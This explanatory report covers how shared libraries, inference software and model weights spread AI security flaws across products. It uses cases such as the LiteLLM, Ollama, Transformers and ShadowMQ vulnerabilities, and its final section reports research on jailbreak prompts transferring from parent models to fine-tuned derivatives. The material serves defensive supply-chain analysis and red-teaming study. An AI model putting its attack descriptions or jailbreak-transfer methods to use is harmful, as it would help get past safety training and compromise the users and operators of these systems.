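# How shared components and widely used products determine how far an AI exploit spreads

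## Why one flaw can affect many products

An AI product is what a person or business runs, such as a chatbot, a phone or a server that answers requests to a language model. Its maker usually writes only a small part of it. The rest consists of components such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), software libraries, file formats, drivers and chips. *Code and System Inventories*, guidance from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that helps suppliers deal with security flaws, explains that most organisations would think it wasteful to write a feature from scratch when they can license it at a reasonable price. The makers of libraries do the same, so libraries contain other libraries.

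A flaw is a weakness in a component or product that someone could use to cause harm, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Because products share components, an exploit developed for one product may also work on others, even if their makers have no dealings with each other. An exploit's reach is the number of installed copies or users it works against at a given time. Reach varies from day to day as people install a product, change its settings or fix it.

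Repairs, like flaws, pass from the maker of a component (upstream) to those who build on it or use the result (downstream). An upstream maker may issue a patch, a change that removes the flaw. Where no patch exists, downstream users must rely on a mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to use or less harmful without removing it. In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) expected machine-learning models to depend on mitigations more than ordinary software does, because a model's behaviour comes from its training data and there is rarely one faulty line of code to correct.

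### The layers of an ordinary AI product

A shop might run a customer-service chatbot on its own servers, using a model with open weights. The developer of such a model has published its parameters for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies.

| Layer | Example | Who supplies it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The chat page, the instructions to the model, the link to the order database | The shop | The shop |
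| Connecting libraries | LangChain | An open-source project | The project publishes a new version; the shop installs it |
| Model weights | Llama 3 | The model's developer, or someone who has adapted the model | The shop can alter its own copy; the developer can only publish another |
| Inference software, which loads the model and runs it | vLLM | An open-source project | The project publishes a new version; the shop installs it |
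| Driver and low-level libraries | cuDNN | Usually the chip maker | The chip maker writes the update; the shop installs it |
| Chip | A graphics processor (GPU) | The chip maker | The chip maker, in new chips; for chips already sold it can offer only workarounds |

*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on systems that combine several models and tools, divides such a system into application, software and hardware. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, divide the software much more finely and leave out the hardware. They selected 48 open-source projects with documented production use, followed each project's declared dependencies, and found 11,508 packages. The dependencies added nearly four lines of code for every line in the 48 projects. No single chatbot contains all of this code, since they chose projects to fill every role from data collection to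 monitoring. But the shop is in the same position on a smaller scale, because it chose a handful of components and received many others with them. The count also leaves out some of what a program needs when it runs, such as the GPU driver, because package managers do not track everything.

Developers have few options at some layers of AI software. *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, a 2026 study of open-source projects, identified five frameworks made specifically for running language models (vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, LMDeploy and FlashInfer) and found few projects that used more than one. A flaw in a popular framework is therefore likely to affect many unrelated products at once, the risk that critics of software monocultures warn about.

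A flaw in one layer can cause damage in others. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how, in early 2026, attackers published a tampered release of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to many different models. The release copied cloud credentials and access keys from the machines that ran it, and the attack did not require a flaw in the models or the chips.

The shop could instead have used a hosted model, one that runs on its provider's servers. The provider would then maintain the chips, drivers, inference software and weights. It alone could change them, and it could do so for all its customers at once. Cesarano and Monperrus note that an operator can restore an earlier version of its own code and instructions but cannot bring back an earlier model once the provider has stopped serving it. They cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%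 in three months, while its provider published no list of changes. Such changes are at best a nuisance for a business that has tuned its product to one model, but the same central control greatly helps anyone who needs to remove a dangerous flaw quickly.

### Two multipliers

A flaw's reach depends on how many products contain the faulty component and how many copies or users each product has. The size of the products can matter more than their number, though people tend to notice the number because a long list of affected suppliers makes news. Suppose a hundred server programs contain a faulty library and each has 2,000 installations, for a total of 200,000 copies. A single phone app with 50 million installations and a flaw that no other product shares has 250 times as many.

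The number of projects that use a flawed component and the number of people it reaches both vary widely. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that scans had flagged as unsafe, for instance because the model's file can run hidden code on the machine that opens it. Only 22.1% of them appeared in the code of any public project on GitHub, where developers publish software. The search didn't cover private code, so the true share is higher. The flagged model with the most mentions was a tiny test model that appeared 976 times in 350 projects, but it had very little reach because it was mainly used in automated software tests that customers never touch.

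Nguyen and colleagues found a small sentiment classifier called distilbert-student in 449 projects and in 82 applications hosted on Hugging Face. Developers had also made 24 derivative models from it by training it further or otherwise changing its weights. One of the 449 projects, activepieces, is distributed as ready-to-run packages, so each installation includes the code that calls the classifier. The reach of a flaw in a shared component can therefore grow with both the number of projects that use the component and the number of times each project is installed.

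The classifier also had more than 655,000 downloads, but downloads are a poor measure of how many people use it. An automated build may download the same file every night, while a single download may serve an application with a million users. A product that contains the classifier is also not necessarily open to attack through it. Nguyen and colleagues note that a model that is dangerous when its file is loaded poses little practical risk if nobody loads it.

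### Three ways of sharing

When many products call one hosted model, they all depend on what is in effect a single copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can appear in all the applications that use it at the same time. The provider can also correct the fault for all of them at once. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* notes that suppliers of hosted software in general can often get a patch to most customers quickly, whereas makers of embedded devices may need to issue new firmware or even replace the device. It cautions that people do not yet agree on what "fixing" a flaw in an AI model means.

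Many products may instead contain their own copies of the same component. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* calls this a vertical supply chain. (CVD, or coordinated vulnerability disclosure, means telling affected suppliers about a flaw privately so that they can prepare fixes before it becomes public.) One upstream maker writes the patch, and every downstream maker then has to build it into its own product and release the update. Android phones were long the textbook example. A patch for a library had to pass from the library's developer to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer, then to the network carrier, and finally to the owner. Each extra step lowered the chance that the patch would arrive in time, or at all.

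Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the period when a supplier has a patch ready but downstream makers have not yet put it into their products. His team found this gap especially often in chips and their drivers. He argues that, for the user, a flaw is fixed only once the update is on the device. By that standard, knowing when a supplier announced a patch is almost no help in judging how far an exploit can spread.

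The third arrangement involves no common component. Several makers may copy the same faulty example from a website, follow the same vague specification or make the same mistake independently. CERT/CC calls this a horizontal supply chain and considers it rarer and harder to deal with, because no single upstream maker can write the patch and every maker has to correct its own version. In one such case, CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 Android apps that failed to secure their connections properly, and dealt with thousands of suppliers. Parallel copies of the same error contributed to the flaw in many of these apps, though CERT/CC does not attribute the whole problem to any one cause. In AI software, developers copied an unsafe piece of code, known as ShadowMQ, from one inference program into others.

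The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and so may share weaknesses. If so, a product's maker cannot assume that an exploit that worked on one model will fail on another company's model. But similar processing alone does not establish that a particular exploit will work on both.

Real cases often mix these arrangements. When several chip makers make the same mistake, as with LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors, each must release its own fix, and each fix must then pass through its own downstream chain.

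### Calculating reach

The two multipliers, together with the conditions that decide whether a given copy is in danger, fit into one sum. For each product, take four quantities:

- *N*, the number of installed copies, or of users if the product is a hosted service;
- *c*, which is 1 if the product contains the faulty component and 0 if it does not;
- *a*, the share of copies open to attack, given how people have set them up and use them;
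- *u*(*t*), the share of those open copies that nobody has yet repaired at time *t*.

Reach at time *t* is the sum of these products over all the products under consideration:

**R(t) = Σ N × c × a × u(t)**

When makers have copied or repeated a mistake, *c* must be 1 for every product with an equivalent flaw, whatever its maker calls the part.

The other terms are all hard to measure, as Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, shows. In May 2026 the security company Cyera published a flaw in Ollama that lets an outsider read parts of a server's memory without logging in. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reports about 300,000 exposed servers, meaning servers that anyone on the internet can contact. A month earlier, the newsletter insecurestack had searched an index of internet-connected machines for exposed Ollama servers and found just over 25,000, as reported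 in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. Cisco's researchers had found 1,139 with the same query in September 2025, and the newsletter attributes part of that increase to better indexing. The twelvefold difference between insecurestack's count and Cyera's can hardly be growth over one month, so most of it must come from differences in method, and any estimate of reach based on such counts is just as uncertain.

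The open share, *a*, depends on circumstances the component's maker does not control. An Ollama server that accepts connections only from its own machine has the same faulty code as an exposed one, but a stranger on the internet cannot send it a request. For models, the share can also depend on the user. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of phone face recognition that adapts to its owner. An input that fools one person's phone may do nothing to another's, although both started from the same base model. Their point applies to models that adapt individually, but not where millions of people use identical weights.

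Evidence on the unrepaired share, *u*, for Ollama is limited but discouraging. *Over 14000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet*, an undated scan by the security vendor Malware Patrol, reports that about 7% of a sample of 4,400 exposed servers ran the latest stable release. This suggests that many operators leave a server alone once it works, but 93% is not an estimate of *u*, because an older release does not necessarily contain any particular flaw. Operators may also not know that an update is urgent. According to the timeline in Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, the flaw's finder warned Ollama in late February about releasing the patch without marking it as a security update, and the public record of the flaw did not appear until May 1.

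Suppose three products all contain the same faulty component, so *c* is 1 throughout. On day 0 an exploit exists and nobody has repaired anything.

| Product | Copies or users | Open to attack | Repaired | Reach on day 0 | Reach on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | 50 million | 10% | 80% by day 90 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Server program | 200,000 | 60% | 20% by day 90 | 120,000 | 96,000 |
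| Hosted service | 5 million | 100% | 100% on day 1 | 5 million | 0 |
| Total | 55.2 million | | | 10.12 million | 1.096 million |

The phone app's figure for day 90, for example, is 50 million × 1 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 1 million.

On day 0 the phone app and the hosted service are equally serious, although the app has ten times as many copies as the service has users. By day 90 the total has fallen by 89%, and more than half of that fall came on day 1, when a single company changed its own servers. Four out of five copies of the phone app have been repaired, which is good by any ordinary standard, but the app still accounts for over nine-tenths of what remains. The server program has hardly improved, and its share of the total has grown from about 1% to nearly 9% because the others shrank faster.

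Comparing two dates also doesn't show how long people stayed exposed. If repairs to the phone app and the server program proceed at a steady pace, the phone app accumulates 270 million copy-days of exposure over the 90 days (an average of 3 million copies, times 90). The hosted service accumulates 5 million user-days and the server program about 9.7 million copy-days. The server program therefore ends up with almost twice the hosted service's exposure, though it began with less than a fortieth of its reach. These units are not quite comparable, because one server may hold the conversations of thousands of people. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* lists prompts, messages and access keys among the data that the Ollama flaw could reveal, but a count of servers doesn't show how many people that data came from.

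The arithmetic for day 90 also assumes that owners patch the copies open to attack at the same rate as the others, but that may be wrong. Eighty per cent of the phone app's copies have the patch, which leaves 10 million without it, and all 5 million open copies could be among those. If the app is open to attack mainly on old phones that no longer receive updates, the exploit can still reach close to 5 million copies on day 90.

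## Finding the faulty component and counting the products that contain it

When someone reports a flaw in an AI product, the first job is to find out which component causes it, because only then can anyone tell which other products are in danger. The work goes in this order:

1. Reproduce the flaw on a separate copy of the product.
2. Remove or replace one layer at a time until the flaw disappears.
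3. Name the component and the versions that contain the flaw.
4. Search for products that use the component directly.
5. Search for products that contain it indirectly, inside some other component.
6. Search for copies of the faulty code in projects that don't use the component at all.

The last three steps give *c* in the formula for reach. Estimating the number of copies, *N*, is a separate task, and the published figures are easy to misread.

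### Narrowing the flaw down

Suppose a customer finds that a certain message crashes a shop's chatbot. The shop sets up a second copy with the same versions and settings, where a crash harms nobody, and sends it the same message. It should try more than once, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. If the copy crashes too, the shop sends the message straight to vLLM, bypassing the chat page and LangChain. If it still crashes, that rules out both of them, and the shop can then load a different model and after that a different inference program, changing one thing at a time.

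The layer whose removal stops the crash isn't always the one at fault. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and running models. A malicious model's configuration file could make the library fetch and run an attacker's code, even with the setting that is supposed to prevent this. The exploit also needs a second package, kernels, which loads specialised code for GPUs. Uninstalling kernels stops the exploit, but the main error is in Transformers, which accepted an internal setting from a file that anyone can write. A tester who relied on removal alone would have reported the wrong package, so someone has to read the code to find the fault.

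A tester can find the affected versions by testing the release halfway between one known to be safe and one known to be faulty, discarding half of the range, and repeating. Six tests are enough to search 64 releases, provided the flaw, once introduced, stayed until somebody repaired it.

Published version ranges often include versions that don't have the flaw. The main public catalogue of flaws, run by the American non-profit MITRE, gives each flaw a CVE number and a record. The record for the Transformers flaw (CVE-2026-4372), MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected and doesn't mention the kernels package. Pluto Security traced the faulty code path to version 4.56.0, which Hugging Face released on August 29, 2025. A company that checks its software only against the record will therefore mark many copies older than 4.56.0 as urgent, although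 this exploit can't affect them.

The same thing happened with LiteLLM. The official range for one of its flaws covers every version before 1.83.0, but Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports that version 1.81.0 already blocked the attack. A maker in doubt has good reason to choose a wider range, since causing some unnecessary work is better than leaving products open to attack. But a range that is too wide inflates any count of affected products.

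### Direct dependents: three libraries that used Hydra

Open-source projects usually list the libraries they need in a public file, so direct dependents are the easiest to find. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced flaws in three quite different libraries to a fourth, Hydra, which Meta maintains. NVIDIA's NeMo is a framework for building AI models, Salesforce's Uni2TS supports models that forecast trends, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, converts images into a form that models can process. All three used Hydra to build parts of a model from a written description.

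The description names the part to build. Hydra accepts the name of any function, including ones that run commands on the machine, and the three libraries passed it whatever name they found in the model's files. A tampered model could therefore run an attacker's code as soon as someone loaded it. Uni2TS and FlexTok stored weights in safetensors, a format designed so that opening a model file can't run code. It didn't help here because the flaw was in how the libraries handled the description that came with the weights.

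Palo Alto Networks notified the makers in April 2025. FlexTok's developers changed their code in June, Salesforce released its fix for Uni2TS on July 31, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. All three makers restricted what their libraries would pass to Hydra. The NeMo flaw is CVE-2025-23304 and the Uni2TS flaw is CVE-2026-22584. Unit 42 gives no CVE number for the FlexTok flaw, so a search of CVE records could miss it.

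Hydra's maintainers added a list of forbidden functions and a warning in the documentation. Unit 42 found the list easy to get around, and as of January 2026 no released version of Hydra contained it.

Searching for Hydra was the right way to count the libraries that might be vulnerable, whether Hydra itself was faulty or the three libraries misused it. In October 2025 Unit 42 identified more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face used, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Each of these needs to be examined, because it is open to this attack only if it lets an untrusted file choose what Hydra builds.

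Hugging Face had more than 700 models in NeMo's format as of January 2026, but the only FlexTok models Unit 42 found there were the EPFL laboratory's own. Unit 42 had found no malicious models that exploited any of the three flaws.

### Indirect dependents: LiteLLM inside other products

Indirect dependents are harder to find than direct ones. *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that developers can build the LiteLLM library into an application or run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that all of an organisation's requests to AI models pass through. The gateway stores the organisation's access keys for every model provider it uses.

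In April 2026 the LiteLLM project disclosed an access-control flaw in its gateway, CVE-2026-35029, unrelated to the previous month's tampered release. The gateway didn't check whether a user who changed its configuration was an administrator, so someone with the lowest level of access could read files on the server or take it over. In the CVE record, MITRE's *LiteLLM affected by privilege escalation via unrestricted proxy configuration endpoint* (2026), the software company Red Hat lists its own affected products. They include OpenShift AI, a platform for building and running AI applications, and Ansible Automation Platform, which companies use to manage their computers. The affected parts are a chatbot in Ansible and, in OpenShift AI, an image (a ready-made bundle of software) named after Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications with language models. A customer couldn't tell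 from either name that LiteLLM is inside.

This is why the security company Check Point, in advice reported by TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, told security teams to look for LiteLLM in places where nobody had installed it as a separate product. An organisation won't find those copies by searching its own purchase records or project files. It has to look inside the images and packages that suppliers deliver, or ask the suppliers.

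Databases of flaws help, but each is incomplete. OSV's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, links to 16 downstream advisories from three issuers. Red Hat isn't one of them, so someone who consulted only OSV would have missed Red Hat's OpenShift AI. The 16 advisories also don't necessarily correspond to 16 products, because an issuer may publish several advisories about the same product or cover many products in one.

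Press reports can differ on which versions a flaw affects. TechRadar, following Check Point, lists all LiteLLM versions before 1.83.9 as exposed to both CVE-2026-35029 and a second flaw, CVE-2026-59823. Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA* reports that the project fixed the first, an access-control flaw, in 1.83.0 and the second in 1.83.9, released on April 17. Upgrading to 1.83.9 is sensible, but a count of products open to CVE-2026-35029 should include only those using versions before 1.83.0.

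A product that contains LiteLLM can't be attacked through the faulty configuration route if it uses only the library and never runs the gateway. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), add in *Security Update* that the attacker must already have a valid key to the gateway. Zenity Labs found this condition easier to meet than it sounds, because a gateway with no master key accepts any request, and many operators keep the example key printed in the documentation. The security company Wiz found that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM servers still accepted the default key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). On Zenity Labs' decoy servers, the first attempts to change the configuration came on April 7, the day after the CVE record appeared.

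A flaw in one of LiteLLM's own dependencies can make LiteLLM's flaws more serious. LiteLLM handles incoming requests with Starlette, a small framework for building web services. In 2026, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed that attackers could use a flaw in Starlette (CVE-2026-48710) to get past LiteLLM's key check and then exploit a flaw in LiteLLM itself (CVE-2026-42271) without a key. Help Net Security notes that LiteLLM's fix included updated Starlette dependencies. Anyone tracing Starlette's dependents therefore needs to continue through LiteLLM to the products that contain it, or they will again miss OpenShift AI's customers.

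### Copied code: ShadowMQ

The searches described so far follow links that projects have declared. When a developer copies a file from another project, the file becomes part of the new project's own code, and the new project may not declare a link to the original.

In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) describes a flaw that his team at the company Oligo Security found in 2024 in how the parts of Llama Stack exchanged messages. Large inference programs often run as several processes, sometimes on several machines, and Llama Stack connected them with a messaging library called ZeroMQ. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that receives a message and turns it back into a Python object using pickle, a tool built into Python. Pickle can run code while it rebuilds an object. This is harmless if the sender is trustworthy, but Llama Stack accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent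 them, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the machine.

Meta repaired the flaw in October 2024. Oligo's team then looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found it in five more projects. The table gives their status on November 13, 2025, when Lumelsky published the account.

| Project | CVE number | What the maintainers did | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data | October 2024 |
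| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a cryptographic check on messages | May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | None given | Made incomplete repairs | Still open |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research) | None given | No repair | Still open |

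Lumelsky counts the vLLM flaw as fixed, while The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that the project left the flaw in the old engine and made the new one the default. Both descriptions fit the same facts, but an operator who has kept the old engine is still open to attack. The Hacker News also reports that NVIDIA fixed TensorRT-LLM in version 0.18.2.

There is very good evidence that SGLang's faulty code was copied from vLLM, since the file opens with a comment that it was "Adapted from vLLM". Lumelsky also reports that Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. For TensorRT-LLM, and for the link between Meta's code and vLLM's, he shows only that the code was nearly identical. This doesn't establish that Meta's flaw was the root cause of the others, as The Hacker News claims. Developers could also have written the same few lines independently, since the function is convenient and,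 as Lumelsky points out, its documentation rarely warns of the danger. He adds that code-writing tools such as ChatGPT repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

A dependency list would have helped little in finding these projects. SGLang's list might include ZeroMQ, but so would the lists of many programs that use ZeroMQ safely, and pickle doesn't appear on such lists because it comes with Python. A scanner that compares SGLang's dependencies with the CVE record for vLLM would find no match, since the faulty file is now part of SGLang's own code. Lumelsky calls known flaws without a CVE number "shadow vulnerabilities". By definition, an automated check against CVE records can't detect them.

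To find copies, someone has to search the code itself. They can start with comments that credit another project, then look for distinctive function names and near-identical passages. The date of each copy also matters. A project that copied the file after the original's maintainers fixed it may have the safe version, but earlier copies keep the flaw however often the original changes. The search covers only code that the searcher can read, so if a company has adapted the same file for a private product, nobody outside will know unless the company checks.

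The number of installations ShadowMQ endangered is hard to estimate. Lumelsky cites SGLang's own list of adopters, which includes xAI, LinkedIn and Oracle Cloud, but the list doesn't show how many servers each company runs or whether outsiders can reach them. His team also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. The scan recognised ZeroMQ by the way it opens a connection, so it also picked up programs that never use pickle.

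### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product, would let a company answer many of these questions without taking its software apart. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began with ordinary software and now also cover AI. Version 3.0 of SPDX, released in 2024, added separate sections for AI models and datasets, with room for details such as how a model was trained and its known limitations.

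CycloneDX lists a model as one component among others, with its licence, documentation and references to outside sources. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate these bills of materials for models on Hugging Face. The tool takes information such as the description, licence and configuration from the model's public page and files, and arranges it in the standard form. It can't add what the model's publisher left out, so the study assessed validity and completeness separately. It first checked that each file was readable and had the expected sections, then measured how much those sections contained. A bill with little in its sections can pass the first check and still be nearly useless to someone looking for a faulty component.

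A bill of materials made from a model's page covers only the model, so the shop would need a second one for the software that runs it, from LangChain down to the driver. If that bill were complete, the shop could see at once whether it had both Transformers and kernels, and in which versions. OpenShift AI's customers could find LiteLLM the same way, and a search for Hydra would return every product that contained it. No one would find ShadowMQ this way unless the makers had recorded where they copied individual files from.

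Even a perfect list of a product's components doesn't show whether a flaw in one of them affects the product. Suppliers can publish that information in a VEX file, a machine-readable statement of which products a known flaw affects. Red Hat did so for the LiteLLM flaw, and its entry in the CVE record marks one other OpenShift AI image as unaffected. These statements save customers a lot of testing if the supplier has examined the product properly.

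### What download figures measure

The best-documented download figure is for the Transformers flaw. Pluto Security used the public records of PyPI, the site from which Python programmers install most libraries, to count downloads of each version over the 27 weeks spanning the release of 4.56.0 and the fix on March 4, 2026. The faulty versions had about 232 million downloads, roughly 35% of the Transformers total.

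This is a careful count of downloads but, as with distilbert-student, a poor measure of how widely people use the component. The exploit also required the kernels package, which had about 1.7 million downloads over the same period, or one for every 136 downloads of a faulty Transformers version. More than 1.7 million installations could have been open to attack, because people also copy ready-made images that already contain the package, but the low download count makes a total close to 232 million very unlikely.

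Pluto Security argues that the need for the kernels package concentrated the risk rather than reducing it, because the package is common on GPU servers that hold cloud credentials and valuable models. The requirement seems to have both reduced and concentrated the risk, since far fewer machines were open to attack but those that were probably held more worth stealing. The number of exposed machines was also growing, as weekly downloads of kernels rose from about 30,000 to about 270,000 during the period.

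Finally, the victim had to load a malicious model. An assessment in the CVE record by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, dated May 26, 2026, lists no known exploitation. But Pluto Security cites a malicious model that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although its victims had to run a suspicious script themselves.

Such conditions are easily lost when others repeat a figure. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* is worded as if the kernels package had been present for all 232 million downloads. Reports on LiteLLM differ even on the number of downloads. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* gives 97 million a month, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* gives "almost 100,000".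 TechRadar's figure of more than 90 million suggests that Infosecurity Magazine's is too low by a factor of about a thousand. Even the correct total would count both the gateway and the library, but only the gateway had the flaw.

Download counts are more useful for tracking change over time. Nearly three months after the repair, faulty versions of Transformers still made up around 23% of weekly downloads, or 7 to 8 million a week. Hugging Face had mentioned the repair in a single line of its release notes, and the CVE record didn't appear until 81 days later, on May 24. The figures don't measure how many machines remained vulnerable, but they show that many automated systems and users kept installing the faulty versions long after a safe one was available.

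### What internet scans measure

An internet scan counts the machines that respond, so repeated downloads don't affect the count. Scans have other problems, and the Ollama flaw (CVE-2026-7482) illustrates most of them.

The flaw is in the code that Ollama uses to load files in GGUF, a common format for storing language models. A file can declare that it contains more data than it does, and Ollama then reads past the end of the file's data into whatever else is in memory. The format itself is not at fault, so a list of every product that uses GGUF would not show which ones have the flaw. Other programs that open these files have to be tested separately.

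Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed, but its advisory doesn't give its method or the versions those servers ran. The Hacker News turned the estimate into a flaw that "likely impacts over 300,000 servers", but only versions before 0.17.1 have the flaw, according to the CVE description it quotes. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the release of 0.17.1 to February 25, ten weeks before Cyera published its estimate. Some operators must have upgraded in that time, if only by chance, and their servers would count as exposed without being vulnerable to this attack.

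A scan from outside can't find servers within a company's own network, but an employee, or an attacker who has already broken into another machine there, could still reach them. Cyera considers businesses that use Ollama as an internal assistant to be among those most at risk, but its scan figure leaves out any that have kept their servers off the internet.

Nobody can work out the number of exposed servers from the number of installations, either. Cyera reports 100 million downloads of Ollama from Docker Hub, a site for ready-made software images, which is more than 300 for every exposed server. Cyera also says Ollama accepts connections from any network by default, but The Hacker News says the Windows version accepts them only from the machine it runs on. A total for all installations would therefore include some that accept connections from other machines and some that don't.

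Another scan conflicts with Cyera's figure, as insecurestack's did. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login. That total covers AI services in general, yet it is about an eighth of Cyera's figure for Ollama alone. An estimate of reach should therefore include the date of the scan, the search used and the share of servers whose version was confirmed. Without these details, it is useful for little more than showing that a problem is large.

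### Tracing derivative models

If the faulty component is a set of model weights, the products to look for include everything built on models derived from those weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if its makers took another model's weights and trained them further, merged them with others or quantised them (stored the numbers less precisely to save memory). A model with the same architecture but newly trained weights doesn't count, though it may share its predecessor's code and the flaws in that code.

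Hugging Face lets publishers name the base model that a new model was built from. Anyone can follow these declarations from a base model to its derivatives, and from those to theirs. A search that stops after one step can miss most of the models. If a base model has 100 declared derivatives, and each of those has five declared quantised versions, that search finds only 100 of the 600.

The declarations are incomplete. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) reconstructed family relationships among models published up to February 3, 2026. It used the base-model tags first and then other information on each model's page, because no single field documented every link. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, people searched descriptions, code repositories and papers by hand. Such searches find parent models that a publisher mentioned outside the proper field, but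 not those the publisher never mentioned.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that 67.04% had a model card, the page where a publisher describes a model. This gives only a rough idea of how many models have undeclared parents, because some models without a card have no parent and some cards leave the parent out. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) has a category for models whose configuration it couldn't obtain because the file was missing, the publisher had made the page private, or someone had deleted the model. People who downloaded such a model earlier can still use it.

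Another approach is to test the models themselves for signs of common descent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) develops such a method and checks it against the base models that publishers declare, which it treats as the most reliable evidence available. This check is reasonable, but it doesn't show how well the method works when a publisher has hidden a model's origin and perhaps altered the model to avoid recognition. In the study's sample of a few hundred models, Google's Gemma 2 2B had 15 derived models and OpenAI's GPT-2 had 12, but these counts don't measure how many derived models either has on Hugging Face.

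The number of declared descendants is a minimum for the number of published derivatives, and it excludes private ones. It may still be higher than the number of models with the flaw, because further training can weaken or remove a behaviour that the parent model had.

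## Testing whether a model's flaw carries over to products built on it

A family tree of derivative models shows where a flaw could have spread, but not whether it did. With a software library, a tester can usually tell by checking the version or reading the code. Nobody can read billions of model weights this way, so the tester has to try the exploit on the derivative. Researchers call it transfer when an exploit developed on one model succeeds on another. Much of the evidence on transfer concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse.

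### Why a derivative may keep its parent's flaws

A language model converts each input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses the last of them to choose its words. These lists are the model's internal representation of the input. If two models represent a harmful request similarly, a prompt that gets past one model's safety training has a good chance of getting past the other's.

Further training starts from the parent model's weights and adjusts them in small steps. Companies normally train lightly because they want to add a speciality while keeping the parent's general abilities. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) adapted seven-billion-parameter models in about 45 minutes each on eight GPUs. They also tried LoRA, a method that takes less computing power. It leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, in this case about 0.06% of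 the parameters. Such training preserves much of the parent's internal representation and may also preserve its weaknesses.

To test this explanation, Tan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the parent's internal representation of a jailbreak, whether the jailbreak would also work on the parent's derivatives. The classifier also worked for derivatives it had not been trained on, and it predicted best when it used the parent's deeper layers. So even before anyone adapted it, the parent partly determined which jailbreaks would transfer.

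### What can stop the exploit

A flaw can survive in a derivative's weights and still be useless to an attacker. Further safety training may teach the derivative to refuse a prompt that its parent accepted. A filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs, may block the prompt or the answer. The product may also restrict what people can enter. For example, if a shop's customers can only choose questions from a menu, they can't type a jailbreak.

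Testing a model on its own can overstate or understate a product's risk, because that risk also depends on the tools the product gives the model. An exploit that makes a model issue refunds won't work in a shop's chatbot that has no access to payments, though the chatbot might still produce text that embarrasses the shop. Tools can also make a product more dangerous than its model. A model that reads a user's incoming email can receive instructions from anyone who knows the address, which can't happen to the same model in a plain chat window.

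### Jailbreaks in 40 derivative models

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model's flaws carry over to its derivatives. They took eight safety-trained open-weight models and made five derivatives of each, using two datasets of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics problems. They then used each parent model to produce jailbreak prompts for 100 harmful requests and tried the prompts on its derivatives. Another language model judged whether each answer was really harmful.

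Their measure is the transfer success rate, the share of all the prompts that worked on both parent and derivative:

**Transfer success rate = prompts that worked on both ÷ prompts tried**

A standard attack, adapted to use only the parent model, had transfer success rates of 9.4% to 39.6%, depending on the parent. The researchers' new attack reached 62.6% to 89.0%. Each figure is an average over a parent's five derivatives.

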